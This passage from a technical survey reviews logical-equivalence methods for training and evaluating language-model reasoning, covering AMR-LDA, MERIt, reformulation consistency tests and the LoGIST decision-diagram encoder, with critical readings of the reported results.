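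An edited theorem can also be a false negative, for example when the edit removes an assumption the theorem never needed. Ye and colleagues told the language model to avoid such cases, but the paper describes no check on the results. Hoche's negatives were less likely to be false because a judge had compared each answer with a reference.

Earlier projects reduced the problem where they could compute which items were equivalent. Agarwal's loss gives matching game states no weight as negatives, and He's loss treats every rewrite of a program as a positive. For problems in ordinary language, someone has to supply the missing labels. Without them, both training and evaluation are distorted. Course-Skill Atlas, for example, counts at most 100 documents as relevant to each query. If a model's top result is relevant but not on that list, it is scored as an error.

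## Logical equivalence as a training signal for reasoning, 2022 to 2026

A program can use the laws of logic to work out the missing labels for some sentences in ordinary language. For example, it can apply the law of contraposition to turn "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever" into the equivalent "If Bob is not clever, then Alan is not kind". Removing the two negations gives "If Bob is clever, then Alan is kind", which uses almost the same words but makes a different claim. The program can therefore produce both positive pairs that differ in form and near-misses that look alike.

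### Training pairs from four laws of logic

Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023) built such pairs automatically in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*. Their method, AMR-LDA, uses a parser to convert a sentence into a graph whose nodes stand for people, actions and properties, and whose links mark relations such as conditions and negations. A program edits the graph, and another network turns the edited graph back into English. The table gives made-up examples of the changes each law produces.

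| Law | Original | Equivalent (positive) | Not equivalent (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | If the oven is hot, the bread is ready. | If the bread is not ready, the oven is not hot. | If the bread is ready, the oven is not hot. |
| Implication | If the oven is hot, the bread is ready. | The oven is not hot, or the bread is ready. | The oven is hot, or the bread is ready. |
| Double negation | The baker is tall. | The baker is not short. | The baker is short. |
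| Commutation | The baker is tired and the runner is fast. | The runner is fast and the baker is tired. | The runner is not fast and the baker is not tired. |

The method also uses random sentences as negatives, which guards against the reversed shortcut. The double negation pairs are not strictly equivalent, because a baker of average height is neither tall nor short.

Bao and colleagues made their pairs from 14,962 artificial sentences about 23 people and animals. They first trained two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using a loss equal to InfoNCE with a single negative. They then trained the models further on multiple-choice questions from two datasets, ReClor (business and law school admission tests) and LogiQA (a civil service exam). The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

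| Source of the contrastive pairs | RoBERTa, ReClor | RoBERTa, LogiQA | DeBERTa, ReClor | DeBERTa, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive training | 53.2 | 34.5 | 70.5 | 39.6 |
| LReasoner's templates | 53.7 | 34.8 | 70.7 | 28.5 |
| Graph edits that ignore the laws | 53.9 | 37.2 | 75.9 | 30.1 |
| Four laws of logic | 56.9 | 38.1 | 77.6 | 39.9 |

The second row uses the pairs from LReasoner, the method in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021). LReasoner had already trained on contexts with similar wording but different logic. The third row comes from a paraphrasing method that randomly removes, swaps, substitutes or inserts parts of the graph.

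DeBERTa's 7-point gain on ReClor is the largest, but paraphrasing alone produced about three-quarters of it. The 95% interval for DeBERTa without contrastive training ran from 61% to 80% over three training runs, so the baseline was very unstable. RoBERTa's gain on ReClor is smaller but better supported, because the intervals with and without AMR-LDA do not overlap.

The team also tested equivalence directly by restating the rules in artificial puzzles. On puzzles that need two rules, RoBERTa scored 99.7% after training on AMR-LDA's pairs and 74.0% after training on LReasoner's. This is weak evidence of transfer, because there is no score for RoBERTa without contrastive training and the puzzles use many of the same names and adjectives as the training sentences.

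These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the same paper, GPT-4 scored 89.6% on ReClor without this training. *LFC-DA* (2025), a later method for generating logical training data, describes AMR-LDA's graph transformations as limited and searches more systematically for equivalent formulas.

### Negatives that a model can reject as false

AMR-LDA's artificial sentences avoid a shortcut that affects real text. *MERIt* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) built contrastive pairs from Wikipedia. For example, the context might be two sentences, one saying that a director made a film and the other that an actress starred in it. The positive is a third sentence that links the director with the actress. To make a negative, the method takes a sentence about two other people, such as one saying that they were brothers, and replaces their names with those of the director and the actress.

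A pretrained language model may reject the negative because it conflicts with known facts, without checking it against the context. Jiao and colleagues therefore added examples in which they replaced some of the names in the context, the positive and the negative with names from other documents. The positive is then also false in the real world, so the model has to use the context to tell the positive from the negative.

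### How often a restated rule changes the answer

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, measured how much logically equivalent rewording still affects general language models. In one example, Aurora studies cinema and does not collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema appreciates film history. If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. The model has to say whether a statement, such as "Aurora contributes to film preservation", is true, false or uncertain.

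The team left the facts and the statement unchanged and restated the rules using three logical laws. Material implication turns "if p, then q" into "not p, or q". Double negation adds two negations that cancel out. De Morgan's laws turn "p or q" into "not both not p and not q". A mixed version applies a randomly chosen law at each step.

The tests used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. On the mixed version, the models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when they were given the original problems twice. Explaining the laws in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on mixed problems from 67.7% to 70.4%, but lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

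The experiment tested only three models, all from 2025. The 20-point figure may also overstate the effect of wording, because the team measured run-to-run noise only on the original problems. Models make more mistakes on the restated problems, and their answers to those problems would probably also vary more between runs.

Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty is not the main cause. Between two restated versions, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. But two equally difficult versions would produce similar rates in both directions even if the model were guessing on the hard problems.

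Some restated rules are also ambiguous in English. One begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and then adds "or she contributes to film preservation". The "not" should cover both videodisks and film history, but a reader could apply it to the videodisks alone. The fact that Aurora does not collect videodisks would then satisfy the rule, and nothing would follow about film preservation, so the answer would change from "true" to "uncertain" without any error in logic.

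### Newer models and explicit reasoning

Gu and Chen (2026) tested newer models in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 questions and four variants of each, and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly.

| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
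| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Five versions also give a model five chances to make a mistake. If it got each version right 98.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 94.6% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning scored far below that, mainly because of contraposition and double negation.

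Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" on nearly half of these questions and their variants, and the scoring counted every such answer as wrong. If any of the questions involved inferring "some" from "all", that answer might be defensible, since in modern logic "all unicorns are white" can be true even if there are no unicorns.

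*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a simpler task, in which a model is given the order of people in a queue as a list of sentences and must determine whether one person is in front of another. The restated version shuffles the sentences and rewords some or all of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". For queues of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. Reasoning therefore removed much of the inconsistency on these shorter problems, but a gap remained in a separate test with 2,048 people, where accuracy with high effort was 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the restated one.

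### A diagram shared by equivalent formulas

Liu's team proposed LoGIST, a training method that gives a language model the same representation of a problem however its rules are worded. It starts with a reduced ordered binary decision diagram, which represents a logical formula as a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Reducing the diagram merges identical parts and removes any question whose two answers lead to the same place.

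The paper's example is the formula F = (x₁ or x₂) and x₃, where each x is true or false:

- **If x₁ is false,** the formula becomes "x₂ and x₃", so the next question is x₂. If x₂ is false, F is false. If x₂ is true, the result depends on x₃.
- **If x₁ is true,** the part in brackets is true whatever x₂ is. The diagram skips x₂ and asks x₃.

Both paths can lead to the question x₃, which appears only once in the diagram. The diagram has three questions, where a full tree would have seven. The table compares this diagram with the one for a near-miss, G = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃.

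| Question | F, if false | F, if true | G, if false | G, if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ask x₂ | ask x₃ | ask x₃ | ask x₂ |
| x₂ | F is false | ask x₃ | ask x₃ | G is true |
| x₃ | F is false | F is true | G is false | G is true |

The formula "(x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)" looks different from F but has the same diagram. When the questions come in the same order, two formulas over the same variables have the same diagram if and only if they are equivalent. This makes the diagram a canonical form, one standard version shared by all equivalent formulas. An ordinary program can build it without machine learning.

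### From the diagram to the language model

LoGIST builds one diagram for each problem from all its facts and rules, joined by "and". The diagram's questions start with the statement to be judged, then go backwards through the rules to the facts those rules depend on. The method has four further steps.

A program gives each diagram a signature that records its shape but not the subject of its questions. Two diagrams with the same signature form a positive pair, so a problem about cinema can match one about cooking. Hard negatives have different signatures but similar sizes, which makes it harder for the encoder to rely on counting questions.

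A graph neural network encodes each diagram, starting with the words of each fact and passing information down the "true" and "false" branches, which it treats differently. It then combines what reaches the two endpoints into one vector. The team trained this encoder with InfoNCE on diagrams from 1,500 artificial problems whose rules were all implications, then froze it.

The alignment step uses a small network to convert the vector to the size that the language model uses. The network is trained to give its output a high cosine similarity with the average of the language model's own vectors for the problem, and to keep it within the main directions in which such averages vary. The comparison of derivations across topics and languages showed that these averages can mostly encode surface features, so this step might reintroduce some information about the topic.

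**Fusion.** The converted vector enters the language model at every eighth layer through gated cross-attention:

h′ = h + tanh(α) · W · a

Here h is the model's vector for one word, a is the output of the attention step, W is a learned matrix, and α is a learned number that controls how strongly the diagram affects that layer. α starts at 0.05, so the diagram's influence is small at first.

Attention normally divides a total weight of 1 among several vectors, depending on the word. Here there is only one vector, so it always receives a weight of 1. By the published formula, each of these layers therefore adds the same vector to every word in the problem. The model can change how it uses that vector later, but the attention step does not select different parts of the diagram for different words.

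### Fewer changed answers and slightly higher accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,500 implication problems with and without LoGIST. They tested it on 900 new implication problems and on restated versions of them, whose logical forms were absent from training. They used three training methods:

- **Supervised training** teaches the model to reproduce worked solutions.
- **GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers to a question, and each earns a reward of 1 if its final choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of the five are right, the average is 0.4, so training favours those two. If all five have the same reward, the comparison favours none of them.
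- **PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses the same rewards but trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect.

The table gives percentages for Llama. "Changed answers" compares the original problems with their mixed versions.

| Training | LoGIST | Changed answers | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | 19.0 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| Supervised | Yes | 15.8 | 69.3 | 65.1 |
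| PPO | No | 30.6 | 71.0 | 61.8 |
| PPO | Yes | 13.9 | 70.8 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | No | 37.1 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | Yes | 16.6 | 73.0 | 66.8 |

With GRPO, LoGIST cut the share of changed answers from 37.1% to 16.6%, but raised accuracy on the mixed problems by only 4.1 points. A model can become more consistent by repeating its mistakes, so Jiang and Zhai report answers that are right in both versions separately from answers that merely agree.

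The table allows a rough version of the same calculation, assuming that every changed answer switched between right and wrong. On that assumption, the share of problems that the GRPO model got right in both versions rose from 47.9% to 61.6%, and the share on which it gave the same wrong answer twice rose from 15.0% to 21.8%. Repeated mistakes would account for about a third of the gain in consistency.

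Llama was also nearly as consistent after supervised training without LoGIST as after GRPO with it. Without the untrained model's score, it is unclear whether training on worked solutions made Llama more consistent or reinforcement learning made it less so. On their queue task, Jiang and Zhai found that GRPO improved transfer to conditions absent from training, while supervised training of a small set of added weights helped little. Which training method works better may therefore depend on the task.

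LoGIST also raised Llama's accuracy on two other sets of logic problems, the expert-written FOLIO and ProverQA. The language model trained on each set's own examples, but the encoder had learned only from the artificial implication problems. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 65.0% on FOLIO and from 62.6% to 65.2% on ProverQA. The FOLIO scores fit a test of 203 questions, so the gain there is six questions. On ProverQA, it is 13 out of 500. All ten comparisons on these two sets, including those with a smaller Qwen model, favoured LoGIST, and this consistency is more convincing than any single gain.

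The team gave Llama a written description of the diagram in the prompt to check whether the diagram alone was enough. After supervised training, accuracy on the mixed problems was 63.9%, compared with 63.5% without the diagram and 65.1% with LoGIST. The share of changed answers rose to 21.3%. The form in which the model receives the diagram therefore matters.

### The answer at the top of the diagram

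However, the diagram contains more than the structure of the problem. Aurora's diagram first splits on whether she contributes to film preservation. The "no" branch leads straight to "false", which means that no situation in which she doesn't contribute fits all the facts and rules. The facts and rules therefore imply that she does.

The same reading works for any problem about a single fact, provided that the premises do not contradict one another. The premises imply the fact if the "no" branch of the first question leads straight to "false", and they imply its opposite if the "yes" branch does. If neither does, the answer is uncertain. When the statement is negated, the answers "true" and "false" are swapped. Building the diagram therefore solves the problem, because the answer can be read from the first question.

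The rest of Aurora's diagram lists settled facts: she appreciates film history, does not collect videodisks and studies cinema. It no longer contains the rules that connect them. LoGIST would therefore treat some problems as a positive pair even though they take different steps to solve. For example, suppose that in one problem A is true, A implies B, and B implies C, while in another A is true and implies both B and C directly. Reaching C takes two steps in the first problem and one in the second, but both diagrams consist of three questions in a row that must all be answered yes. LoGIST's definition of structure is closer to ContraCode's, which is based on a program's output, than to one based on the steps.

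The encoder may therefore produce the gains by helping the language model recognize equivalent rules, or by passing on part of the answer. The model does not read the answer reliably, since Llama with LoGIST reached only 66.8% on the mixed problems, while a simple program could get every problem right from a correct diagram. The model also gained little from the written description, which states the same first question in the prompt. But even a faint signal about the answer could account for a gain of a few points. Moving the first question to the end of the diagram would make the answer harder to read off, and a probe could test how much of the answer the encoder's vector contains.

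### What the contrastive encoder adds

The diagram also guarantees part of the invariance before any training. Equivalent versions of a problem have identical diagrams, so even an encoder with random weights gives them identical vectors. Contrastive training can therefore only affect how the encoder represents different problems and how easily the language model can use the vectors.

An appendix tests this with Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO, comparing LoGIST with the contrastively trained encoder to LoGIST with a randomly initialized one. The scores are accuracy in per cent.

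| Version | Original | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 64.5 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Random encoder | 65.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Contrastive encoder | 65.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.0 |

The random encoder raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points across the four restated sets, and the contrastive encoder raised it by 3.0, so about five-sixths of the gain depended on the contrastive training. Both versions add the same fusion layers, so the extra weights cannot be the main explanation.

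The comparison reports only accuracy, so it does not show how much of the fall in changed answers came from the contrastive encoder and how much from the shared diagram. It also can't separate structure from the answer, because the contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent the pattern of branches, including the top branch.

Liu and colleagues also examined how the encoder represents a chain of rules. They subtracted the vectors for the earlier rules and for the next rule from the vector for the full chain. The remainder pointed in nearly the same direction across problems, with an average alignment of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the language model's own text vectors. As with a successful probe, this consistency may not be what improved the answers.

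### Diagrams built from the text alone

The main experiments used the correct formulas for every problem, which a user starting from ordinary text would not have. In another appendix, the original Llama model translated each test problem into formulas before LoGIST built the diagram. On the mixed problems, only 15.3% of the translations matched the correct formulas exactly, but 73.6% had the right structure. The mismatches were mostly due to different names for properties.

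With these imperfect diagrams, the GRPO model's accuracy on the mixed problems was 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with the correct formulas and 62.7% without LoGIST, so it kept about 70% of the gain. But two equivalent texts can now produce different diagrams if Llama mistranslates one, so their vectors are no longer guaranteed to match. The appendix reports accuracy for this test but not the share of changed answers.

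If the translations with the right structure also lead to the right diagrams, a program that simply read off the first question would answer at least 73.6% of the mixed problems correctly, 8 points better than the language model that received the same diagrams through LoGIST.
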